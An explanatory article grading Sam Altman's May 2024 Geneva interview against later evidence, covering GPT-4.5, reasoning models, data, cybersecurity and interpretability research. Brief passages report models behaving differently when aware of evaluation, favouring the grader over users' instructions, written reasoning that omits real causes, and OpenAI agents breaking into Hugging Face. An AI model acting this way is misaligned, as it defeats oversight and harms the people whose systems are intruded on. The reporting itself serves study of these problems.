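# Sam Altman's May 2024 Interview at the AI for Good Summit: What He Said and How It Aged

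## The interview and the state of OpenAI in May 2024

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. On 30 May 2024 he appeared by video link at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva, where Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of the American magazine The Atlantic, interviewed him from the stage for about 45 minutes. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, runs the summit with about 40 other UN bodies. According to the think tank IISD, the two-day meeting was meant to identify practical uses of AI that could speed up progress toward the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Government leaders from many countries were in the room.

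Altman said in the interview that OpenAI's next model would be much better in some areas, and that the company had not worked out how to explain what goes on inside its models. He would not discuss how OpenAI might change its governance. He expected AI to change the social contract, but only over a long period.

Thompson had a business tie to Altman. On 29 May, the day before the interview, The Atlantic announced a partnership with OpenAI. Axios' *The Atlantic, Vox Media ink licensing, product deals with OpenAI* (2024) reported that the multi-year agreement let OpenAI train models on the magazine's archive and use current articles to answer ChatGPT users, with a citation and a link. Neither side disclosed the price. The Atlantic's product team also got privileged access to OpenAI's technology, according to OpenAI's *A content and product partnership with The Atlantic* (2024).

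SecurityWeek's *OpenAI’s Altman Sidesteps Questions About Governance, Johansson at UN AI Summit*, an Associated Press (AP) report of the interview, mentions the deal when it notes that Thompson let an evasive answer go without a follow-up. AP had signed its own deal with OpenAI in July 2023, according to a list in VentureBeat. The transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024), does not mention the partnership. Still, the interview is hard to call soft. Thompson asked why OpenAI kept releasing models it did not understand, questioned Altman about criticisms from former directors, whom he named, and pressed for more when Altman tried to close the subject of governance.

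A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Interpretability is the study of how the computations inside a model produce its behaviour. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

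Definitions of AGI differ. AP's report called it "better-than-human AI", while Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, described a single system as smart as any person. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said GPT-6 Astra could qualify as AGI when the company released it in September 2026. Altman gave no date for AGI in Geneva, so there is no forecast of its timing to assess.

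### OpenAI's month before the interview

On 13 May OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. It was not the successor to GPT-4. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) reports that the model only matched GPT-4 Turbo, the company's existing model, on English text and code. It was better in other languages, faster and cheaper, but it improved most in speech. ChatGPT's older voice mode used three models in turn, to transcribe the user's speech, write a reply and read it aloud. It took 2.8 or 5.4 seconds on average to respond, depending on which model wrote the reply. GPT-4o handled all three steps in one network and answered in about a third of a second, roughly the pace of human conversation. OpenAI demonstrated the new speech feature at the launch but delayed its release.

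The next day OpenAI announced that Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, was leaving. Jan Leike resigned the same day, Quartz reported. The two led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI had set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems more intelligent than people. On 17 May Leike explained his resignation in public posts, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25.

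If Kahn's sources were right, a broken promise also lay behind the resignations. When the team was founded, OpenAI publicly pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured to that date, spread over four years. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got anything close to that share, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Leike had also complained, under his own name, of "struggling for compute". The exact shortfall can't be calculated because, according to one source, OpenAI never told the team how it would count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year or very little until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

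Kahn's sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their shares. OpenAI's exit agreements let the company take back vested equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman posted that he had not known of the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed" by it, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork. Because those terms may have discouraged people from speaking out, the number of public critics in May 2024 may understate how many people had concerns about OpenAI.

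The dispute over GPT-4o's voice broke out on 20 May. Commentators had noticed that "Sky", one of ChatGPT's five voices, sounded like the actress Scarlett Johansson, who played an AI companion in the 2013 film *Her*. In a statement quoted in the BBC's *Scarlett Johansson 'shocked' by AI chatbot imitation* (2024), Johansson said that she had turned down Altman's request to voice the system, that he had approached her agent again just before the launch, and that he had hinted at a deliberate likeness by tweeting the single word "her". OpenAI had paused the voice the day before. Altman replied that the voice belonged to another actor and that OpenAI had never intended it to resemble Johansson's.

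The records support him on the first point. OpenAI's *How the voices for ChatGPT were chosen* (2024) dates the casting call to May 2023, the recording sessions to June and July, and Altman's first conversation with Johansson to 11 September. For The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show*, reporters saw documents and heard the actor's first voice test, and they found that her natural voice sounded identical to Sky. Some of those documents came from OpenAI, but the casting directors and the actor's agent gave the same account.

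OpenAI's intent is harder to establish. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer whom the Post consulted, thought the tweet and the repeated approaches to Johansson counted against the company, because it would have had little reason to go back to her days before the launch if it had no interest in the likeness.

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that fired Altman in November 2023, and left it when he returned days later. On 26 May 2024, they argued in The Economist that AI companies could not govern themselves and that governments had to regulate them, Business Insider reported. Two days later, on the podcast The TED AI Show, Toner accused Altman of withholding information from the board and sometimes "outright lying" to it, and said the directors had learnt of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024).

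Also on 28 May, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board. Bret Taylor, the board's chairman, led it with fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman himself, and five senior staff joined them. The committee had 90 days to review the company's safeguards and make recommendations to the full board. In the same notice, OpenAI (2024) disclosed that it had begun training its "next frontier model", which it expected to reach "the next level of capabilities on our path to AGI". Thompson asked Altman about this model two days later.

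The committee got a sceptical reception. Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024) pointed out that company insiders filled it, and Fortune (2024) wrote that Altman would lead a new team with the same charge as the one he had just dismantled. The comparison is poor because the old team, Superalignment, did research, while the committee gave advice. The research passed to John Schulman, another co-founder, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI adds new safety committee as it begins training next big model*. A better objection is that Altman sat on a committee meant to review the safety of projects he ran.

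### The claims and how to grade them

The table lists Altman's main claims in the order he made them, with quotations from Digital Watch's transcript. Some claims combine two types, usually because he asserted something and then declined to support it.

| Altman's claim | Type | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| AI already makes software developers more productive, and other trades will follow | Statement of fact and forecast | Measured output with and without AI tools |
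| Cybersecurity "could be quite a problem" | Forecast | Recorded attacks that relied on AI |
| GPT-4o covers the main language of 97% of people well | Statement of fact | Test scores by language, weighted by speakers |
| The next model will be "hugely better in some areas" and less so in others | Forecast | Its results against GPT-4, task by task |
| OpenAI has the data it needs for that model | Statement of fact | The model's release, and disclosures about its training |
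| OpenAI has "not solved interpretability" | Statement of fact | Published methods and how much behaviour they explain |
| OpenAI's systems are "generally considered safe and robust" | Statement of fact | Incident records, outside evaluations, expert opinion |
| Moving the Superalignment staff closer to other researchers will help | Forecast | Later safety research and accounts from staff |
| The Sky voice is not Johansson's and was not meant to be | Statement of fact | Casting records and recordings |
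| Some 10 or 20 language models will get much of the use, and China will have its own | Forecast | Usage figures by model and country |
| The web will not become incomprehensible | Forecast | The share of machine-written pages, and how well people find what they need |
| AI will help the poorest more than the richest | Forecast | Income data within and between countries |
| People will still find jobs, and the social contract will change slowly | Forecast | Employment figures, new tax and welfare laws |
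| OpenAI will release models in steps and learn from their use ("iterative deployment") | Intention | Its record of releases |
| Letting the wider world elect a governance board, or something like it, would be good | Intention, then refusal to answer | Whether OpenAI sets one up |
| Toner's account of the ChatGPT launch is wrong | Statement of fact, then refusal to answer | Board papers, other directors' testimony |

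Each claim gets one of five verdicts. A claim *held* if the evidence up to December 2026 agrees with what Altman said, and *failed* if the evidence contradicts it. It *partly held* if he was right about one substantial part and wrong about another, or right about the direction but wrong about the size or timing. It is *untestable* if its wording is too loose for any result to count against it, or if only OpenAI has the evidence. It is *still open* if a known test could settle it but has not yet done so. A refusal to answer is not a claim, so where Altman refused, the verdict applies to what he said before refusing.

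### The press reports and the transcript

AP led with the questions Altman avoided. It described him as "fending off thorny questions" about governance, the voice and the former directors, and left out his forecast for the next model. The emphasis was fair on governance, since Altman answered "I will pass" when asked to say a little more. It was less fair on Toner, because AP quoted his disagreement with her but omitted his reason, that OpenAI had discussed a release plan with the board. The story also placed Leike's criticism after the Johansson controversy, although Leike posted three days before Johansson's statement.

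The Observer, a US news site, led its coverage with interpretability. In early June Futurism reused the Observer's quotation from Altman under the headline *Sam Altman Admits That OpenAI Doesn't Actually Understand How Its AI Works* (2024), and the Philippine site Inquirer.net ran *Sam Altman admits OpenAI doesn’t understand how AI works* (2024). Both headlines overstate what Altman conceded. Thompson had asked whether OpenAI had solved the problem of understanding a model at the level of its individual neurons, the small computing units inside it, and Altman said it had not. OpenAI does understand a good deal else, such as how it builds and trains a model and how the model behaves in tests.

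Futurism also wrote that the question had "stumped" Altman, but the transcript does not support this. The headlines did have some basis, because Thompson's next question assumed that OpenAI did not understand what was happening inside its models, and Altman did not dispute that. He argued that there were other ways to understand them.

Altman had made the same admission earlier that month, when he told Harvard Magazine (2024) that OpenAI was working on the problem but had nothing to show that it had "cracked" it.

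Other outlets emphasized different parts of the interview. Digital Watch, which covers digital policy, put regulation in the headline of its news report (*Sam Altman*). Tencent Tech ended the title of its article, *奥特曼谈AI的机遇与人类自我反思,顺便夸了中国* (2024), by saying that Altman had praised China in passing. In the English transcript, he said he expected China to have its own large language model, different from the rest of the world's. Tencent's introduction also said he predicted that 10 to 20 models would "survive", but he had predicted hundreds or thousands, with 10 or 20 getting much of the use.

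The English transcript also needs care because software produced it from the recording, and Digital Watch warns that it is not an official record and may be inaccurate. GPT-4o appears as "GPT-4.0" and ChatGPT as "Chat2BT". Thompson's question about whether machines can replicate everything in the human brain appears inside one of Altman's answers. The machine-written summary above the transcript has a worse error, stating that GPT-4o covers 97% of the world's primary languages. Altman had said 97% of people, which is a much easier target because a small number of languages covers most people.

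The best-known lines are safe to quote. AP's wording matches the transcript on the voice, governance and Toner, and Inquirer.net's matches it on "not solved interpretability" and "safe and robust". None of these reports quotes the forecast for the next model, so its wording needs checking against AI for Good's video, *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)*. Altman's last piece of advice to the audience also needs checking. The software rendered it as "don't assume that we're gonna ask them to cut off here", where "ask them to" is very probably a transcription error for "asymptote", a level at which progress flattens out. Altman had said earlier that OpenAI did not expect to be near one.

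## The forecast of a much better next model

OpenAI had just begun training a new model when Thompson asked whether to expect linear, exponential or "asymptotic" improvement. Altman said OpenAI did not expect to be near an asymptote. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he predicted that the model would be "hugely better in some areas and surprisingly not as much better in others", and said this had been true of every earlier model. He also expected progress on some things people had not thought possible.

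Altman had made a bolder forecast at Harvard at the start of May, four weeks earlier. According to a timeline kept by the AI writer Alan D. Thompson, he said that GPT-5 would not be better "in this way or that way" but simply smarter, with progress in all capabilities at once. In Geneva he dropped the claim of all-round progress. Predicting uneven gains was safe because nearly every new model improves unevenly, so the accuracy of his forecast depends on whether the gains were huge in any area.

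### Which model he meant

Altman did not name the model. The best candidate is Orion, which OpenAI released as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two months earlier, Seetharaman (2024), in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, reported in The Wall Street Journal that Orion was in trouble, citing anonymous people close to the project. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI had made at least two large training runs, each lasting months and costing about half a billion dollars in computing, and each fell short of the researchers' hopes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* quotes the report at length.

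Orion was certainly GPT-4.5. Altman called GPT-4.5 "the model we called Orion internally" in a post of 12 February 2025, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. The model announced in May 2024 was probably Orion, though this is an inference. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on a talk OpenAI gave in April 2025, team members said they started the project about two years earlier and worked on it for a year before training began. That puts the start of training in spring 2024. They also said GPT-4.5 took almost all of OpenAI's effort, so the company is unlikely to have been training another frontier model at the same time.

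The link is weaker because OpenAI did at least two large training runs, and the one it announced in May may not have produced the released model. OpenAI also wrote in the technical paper released with GPT-4.5 that it was "not a frontier model", although the company had promised one in May. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) reports that OpenAI deleted the line within hours without explanation. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had meant Orion to be GPT-5 and gave it a lesser name because it never showed a large enough advance across the board.

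### GPT-4.5's results

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gives scores for GPT‑4.5, GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI had already released. A reasoning model is trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in written steps before it answers.

| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
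| School mathematics competition (AIME 2024) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| Knowledge questions in many languages (MMMLU) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| Questions that include images (MMMU) | 74.4% | 69.1% | no score |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer Diamond) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |
| Repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every line, by margins ranging from under four to 27 percentage points. It also correctly answered 62.5% of a set of short factual questions, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. But human testers preferred its answers only 57 to 63% of the time, depending on the kind of request.

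The gains were expensive. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens (words or parts of words) and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, according to *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*. That was 15 to 30 times the price of GPT-4o, and OpenAI said at launch that it might not keep offering the model to developers. Altman wrote that GPT-4.5 "won't crush benchmarks" and recommended it for a "different kind of intelligence". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, called it "a nothing burger".

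OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, disagreed that the method was failing. He told Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, that extra computing power and data still brought "the same returns", and that GPT-4.5 performed as OpenAI had projected from earlier models. He also said OpenAI stops and restarts all its large training runs, so the interruptions to this one meant little.

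*Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, published before the launch, relayed reports that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. According to Chen, each half-step in the numbering stands for about ten times the computing power. GPT-3 to GPT-4 was two half-steps and GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 only one, so a smaller gain was to be expected. But he was speaking on launch day for the company that made the model, and his argument doesn't explain why OpenAI would have planned to call it GPT-5.

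Altman's forecast partly held for the model then in training. He was right that the improvement would be uneven, and the gain in mathematics was large. But that gain is hard to call huge, because a smaller model already on sale scored more than twice as high on the same test.

### How reasoning models changed the picture

Until 2024, OpenAI had improved its models mainly through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Each new model was bigger and was trained on more text. To make a reasoning model, a developer gives a pretrained model problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out a chain of steps and an answer. If the answer is right, training makes similar steps more likely, and over many rounds the model gets better at breaking problems down and finding its own mistakes. It can also do better on hard questions by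 writing for longer, which moves some of the computation from training to use.

OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. It was built on GPT-4o, so its advantage over GPT-4o can't have come from a larger pretrained model. The comparison of o3-mini with GPT-4.5 also suggests that reasoning models' gains don't come from a larger pretrained model. o3-mini did much better in competition mathematics and software repair, where a program can check the work, but it did worse on the freelance jobs and knew far fewer facts.

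OpenAI then combined the two methods. In his February 2025 post, Altman said GPT-4.5 would be the company's last model without a chain of thought, and that GPT-5 would incorporate o3, the successor to o1. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). GPT-4.5 had scored 38.0% less than six months earlier.

Altman almost certainly had reasoning models in mind in Geneva, though he did not mention them. Chen said in February 2025 that OpenAI had been working on them for a year and a half to two years. When Altman said there was "a lot of headroom", he knew of a second way to improve the models that most of his audience had not heard of.

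### Progress up to late 2026

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has the best-known long-running measure of progress. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time the humans took. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. This does not mean the model works for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the tasks are tidier than most real jobs.

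| Model | Time horizon (50% success) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (April 2025) | about 110 minutes | *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | about 5 hours | Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | about 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | about a working week | Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* |

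The two Claude models come from Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew about twentyfold in the 17 months from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. METR's original paper found that the horizon had doubled every seven months since 2019. Faisal, relying on a report in The Information, says it now doubles every 3.6 months. Ajeya Cotra of METR guessed in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this was much too low.

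The later figures are rough. The margin of error for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few long tasks left that the model could fail, and in May 2026 METR declared readings above 16 hours unreliable. In November, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models, while difficulty climbs steadily for longer ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps. If anything, this makes the growth since 2025 more impressive than the growth before it.

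Naam (2026) makes a more serious objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI, and models reliably finish only far shorter tasks there. Naam extrapolated METR's series from other benchmark scores and got a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes. The ratio is still 33 when he compares like models with like. METR's November update shows a similar gap. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

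These findings limit what we can infer about ordinary work from the horizon. They don't show that progress has stopped, and Naam himself reports that OpenAI's internal figure rose between June and October, though more slowly than forecast.

Mathematics is the clearest case of progress that few people expected. At the time of the interview, OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4o, solved fewer than one in ten problems from a school competition. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. About 10,000 of its AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having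 seen. In October the company proved half of a second Millennium problem, on quantum Yang–Mills theory. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), outside experts who accepted the proof, complained that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. Both disputes are about credit, and both proofs stand.

Altman's forecast was right about the overall trajectory. Progress was not close to leveling off, and the gains in mathematics and programming were very large.

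Altman has since become more confident about AGI. In his January 2025 essay *Reflections*, he wrote that OpenAI now knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", which he had not claimed in Geneva.

### Whether OpenAI had enough data

Thompson also asked whether training on synthetic data, which is produced by AI models rather than by people, would corrupt the next model, since the web was filling with such text. Altman answered that quality mattered more than origin, since people also write bad text, and that OpenAI had what it needed for this model.

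Good evidence supports this worry. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each of several later generations on the output of the one before. The models degraded in a process the researchers called model collapse. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because a model produces them less often than they appear in its training data. Small errors then built up until the output was nonsense.

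Altman's reply was sound on this point, because the experiment assumed that developers throw away most of the human text, which none of them needs to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of that text in every round, the damage was slight. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) kept all the existing data and added each generation's output to it, and the errors stayed within a fixed limit however many generations they trained. Reasoning models offer another way to avoid the problem, because they learn from their own written attempts and checking the answers removes most of the bad ones.

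His statement that OpenAI had enough data was less so. According to the Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI's researchers decided during Orion's development that they needed more varied, high-quality data than the public internet could supply. The company hired programmers and mathematicians to write new material and explain their reasoning, but this was very slow. A thousand people writing 5,000 words a day would need months to produce one billion tokens, and about 5,000 years to match the estimated 13 trillion tokens in GPT-4's training set.

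OpenAI also had o1 generate data for Orion, TechSpot reported. The company confirmed part of this at the launch, when it said it had developed ways to train large models on data from smaller ones. The claim partly held, because OpenAI had enough data to finish a model, though apparently not enough for the model it wanted.

Altman told Thompson that it would be "very strange" if the best way to train a model were to generate a quadrillion tokens and feed them back in. He thought the real question was how to learn more from less data. OpenAI staff later came to the same view, saying in the April 2025 talk that data had replaced computing power as the limit on their best models. People learn from far less text than any language model, and the team expected to close the gap through improvements of 10% or 20% at a time.

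### Cybersecurity, rival models and the web

When asked what the first big harm from AI would be, Altman named cybersecurity, though he wasn't sure it would come first. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, issued emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Researchers had found the flaws with help from OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation restricted access to their sites for fear of attack, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

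Little damage seems to have followed. By 26 October, SC Media UK knew of successful attacks only on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left open. The PHP case shows how much disruption AI can cause just by finding flaws faster than people can repair them. OpenAI's own agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, which is better evidence of actual harm. Altman had said only that cybersecurity "could be quite a problem", and he was right.

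Asked about the next three years, Altman guessed that there would be 10 or 20 heavily used language models, so his forecast runs to May 2027. He stressed that nobody could be confident about this. China does have its own models, as he expected. By early 2025 Kahn counted the Chinese company DeepSeek among those able to take the lead in AI, and METR has since tested models from Alibaba and Moonshot.

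Whether the figure of 10 or 20 is right depends on what counts as one model. Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added more than 20 models to its series, but they came from only seven developers. METR does not try to test every important model, and its list does not show how many people use each one. Altman was right about China, but it is not yet clear whether he was right about the number.

Altman was more definite about the web, saying he did not worry that it would become incomprehensible or "covered with spam-generated articles". For *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), the marketing firm Graphite ran a sample of 65,000 English-language articles through software that detects machine-written text. Graphite found that AI was writing about half of all new articles by late 2024, after which the share levelled off. The figure is approximate because such software makes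 mistakes. It also found that people wrote about 86% of the articles in Google's search results, so most readers rarely see the AI-written ones.

Social media may be worse. In September 2025 Altman posted that a lot of Twitter accounts now seemed to be run by language models, though he had never taken the "dead internet theory" very seriously before. That theory holds that machines produce most of what appears online. His forecast was partly right. People can still find their way around the web, but it filled with machine-written articles much faster than he expected.

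## The admission that interpretability was not solved

Thompson introduced the subject by reminding Altman of an interview from the year before. In it, Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, had asked Altman whether anything could make him much less worried about AI's effects. As Thompson remembered it, Altman answered that it would help to understand what was happening inside a model, even in one neuron. Thompson gave the example of a developer who wants a model to teach chemistry but not how to make a chemical weapon, and who would like to control this inside the model and not only at the interface. He asked whether OpenAI had solved that problem.

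Altman said interpretability had not been solved. According to Digital Watch's transcript, he was excited about several lines of research, but none was close to the point where "everybody can go home". He thought interpretability could become one part of a package for making and verifying safety claims.

Thompson then asked whether this was an argument against releasing more powerful models. Altman replied that nobody understands Thompson's brain neuron by neuron either, yet people know he can follow rules, and they can ask him to explain his thinking. He said the models' behaviour was "extremely well characterized" and that developers had got them to be "generally considered safe and robust" faster than he and many others in the field had expected.

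### The comparison with the brain

Altman was right that people can trust something without knowing how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieved pain. Behavioural tests can show how often a model fails at a given kind of task and whether a new model fails less often than the old one.

Tests are much less able to rule out rare failures. If a model doesn't fail in 10,000 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. For a product with 100 million uses a day, that still allows up to about 30,000 failures daily. Even this limit holds only if the trials resemble real use, and people keep finding new uses for language models.

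Everyone has a lifetime's experience of how other people get tired, lie, panic or misunderstand, and can guess from a person's conduct in one setting how they will act in another. Nobody has comparable experience with language models. Altman made much the same point a few minutes later, when Thompson asked why OpenAI's products seemed so human. He said it was a mistake to assume that the models think like humans or have human-like capabilities or limitations, and that he tried to think of them as "an alien intelligence". That is sensible advice, but it weakens his earlier answer, which relied on a likeness between models and people.

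Asking a model to explain itself is also of limited use, because its explanation is weak evidence of how it reached an answer. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. People misreport their own reasoning too, so their explanations are also weak evidence, and this example doesn't show that models are worse than people.

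Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, describes joint work with OpenAI in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Models in that work behaved differently depending on their awareness of evaluation and oversight. The two companies also found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models could increasingly favour whatever the grader preferred over users' instructions. If a model can tell a test from real use, thousands of good test results may reveal little about how it behaves elsewhere.

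### Golden Gate Claude

When Altman was asked for the most important progress in interpretability, he named work by Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI. About a week earlier, Anthropic had let the public try a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet whose answers kept returning to the Golden Gate Bridge.

The research behind it addressed an old difficulty in interpreting individual neurons. At each step, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, which measure the activity of its neurons. Researchers would like each neuron to stand for one concept. But models represent many more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron responds to many unrelated things and one concept is spread over many neurons. Understanding a model "neuron by neuron", as Altman put it, would not help much even if it were possible.

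Anthropic looked for features instead, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. To find them it used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network with two parts. The encoder turns the model's activity, *x*, into a far longer list of feature strengths, *f*, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original activity from the few features that are active. Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity as small as possible:

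loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σᵢ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖

Here *x̂* is the rebuilt activity and *d*ᵢ is the pattern that the decoder adds for feature *i*. The first term grows when the reconstruction loses information, the second grows when many features are active at once, and the constant λ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, the network could copy the activity perfectly and researchers would learn nothing from the copy. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature.

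Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active for any one token, and they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's activity, which may leave up to 35% unexplained. About two-thirds of the features were never active in a large sample of text.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. To test what the feature did, the researchers fixed it at ten times its highest normal strength while the model ran. The model then claimed to be the bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, the version Anthropic released to the public, brought up the bridge in reply to unrelated questions, although nobody had instructed it to do so or retrained it. Because changing the feature changed the model's behaviour, the experiment showed that the feature helps cause that behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

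This is close to the control Thompson had asked about. A developer could try to find the features for chemical weapons and turn them down, but the names given to features are unreliable. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of critical notes on the research, welcomes the result but points out that most of the time the bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The name fits only when the activation is strong. A developer who switched off a "weapons" feature might disturb unrelated answers, and could not be sure that the autoencoder had found every feature that mattered.

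### Interpretability after the interview

OpenAI published its own similar study a week after the interview. Its researchers trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. They kept a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero, instead of penalising active features. To measure how much the method missed, they replaced GPT-4's activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The model then performed only as well as one trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features left out much of what made GPT-4 better than its predecessors. Sutskever and Leike co-wrote the study, though both had left the company by the time it appeared.

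A list of features shows which concepts are active but not how the model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers tried to trace these steps, or circuits, in the same work that produced the arithmetic example. For a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found that features for Texas became active first and then led to "Austin". When they swapped in the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the mechanism.

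OpenAI has tried to build models that are easier to understand in the first place. In November 2025 it described models whose training forced nearly all the connections between neurons to zero. Researchers could then isolate the few parts that did a simple job, such as closing quoted text in a program with the matching quotation mark. These models are tiny by current standards, and training them takes far more computing power than training ordinary models of the same ability. Nobody has shown that the approach works at the size of GPT-4, let alone GPT-6 Astra.

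Developers increasingly rely on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, but this text can omit what led to the answer. Google DeepMind wants interpretability tools partly for this reason, and Axios quotes the company as looking for "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state".

Capabilities may be growing faster than the means of checking them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. In a December update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. If that is right, good behaviour in one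 setting is a poor guide to behaviour in another, which strengthens the case for looking inside the model.

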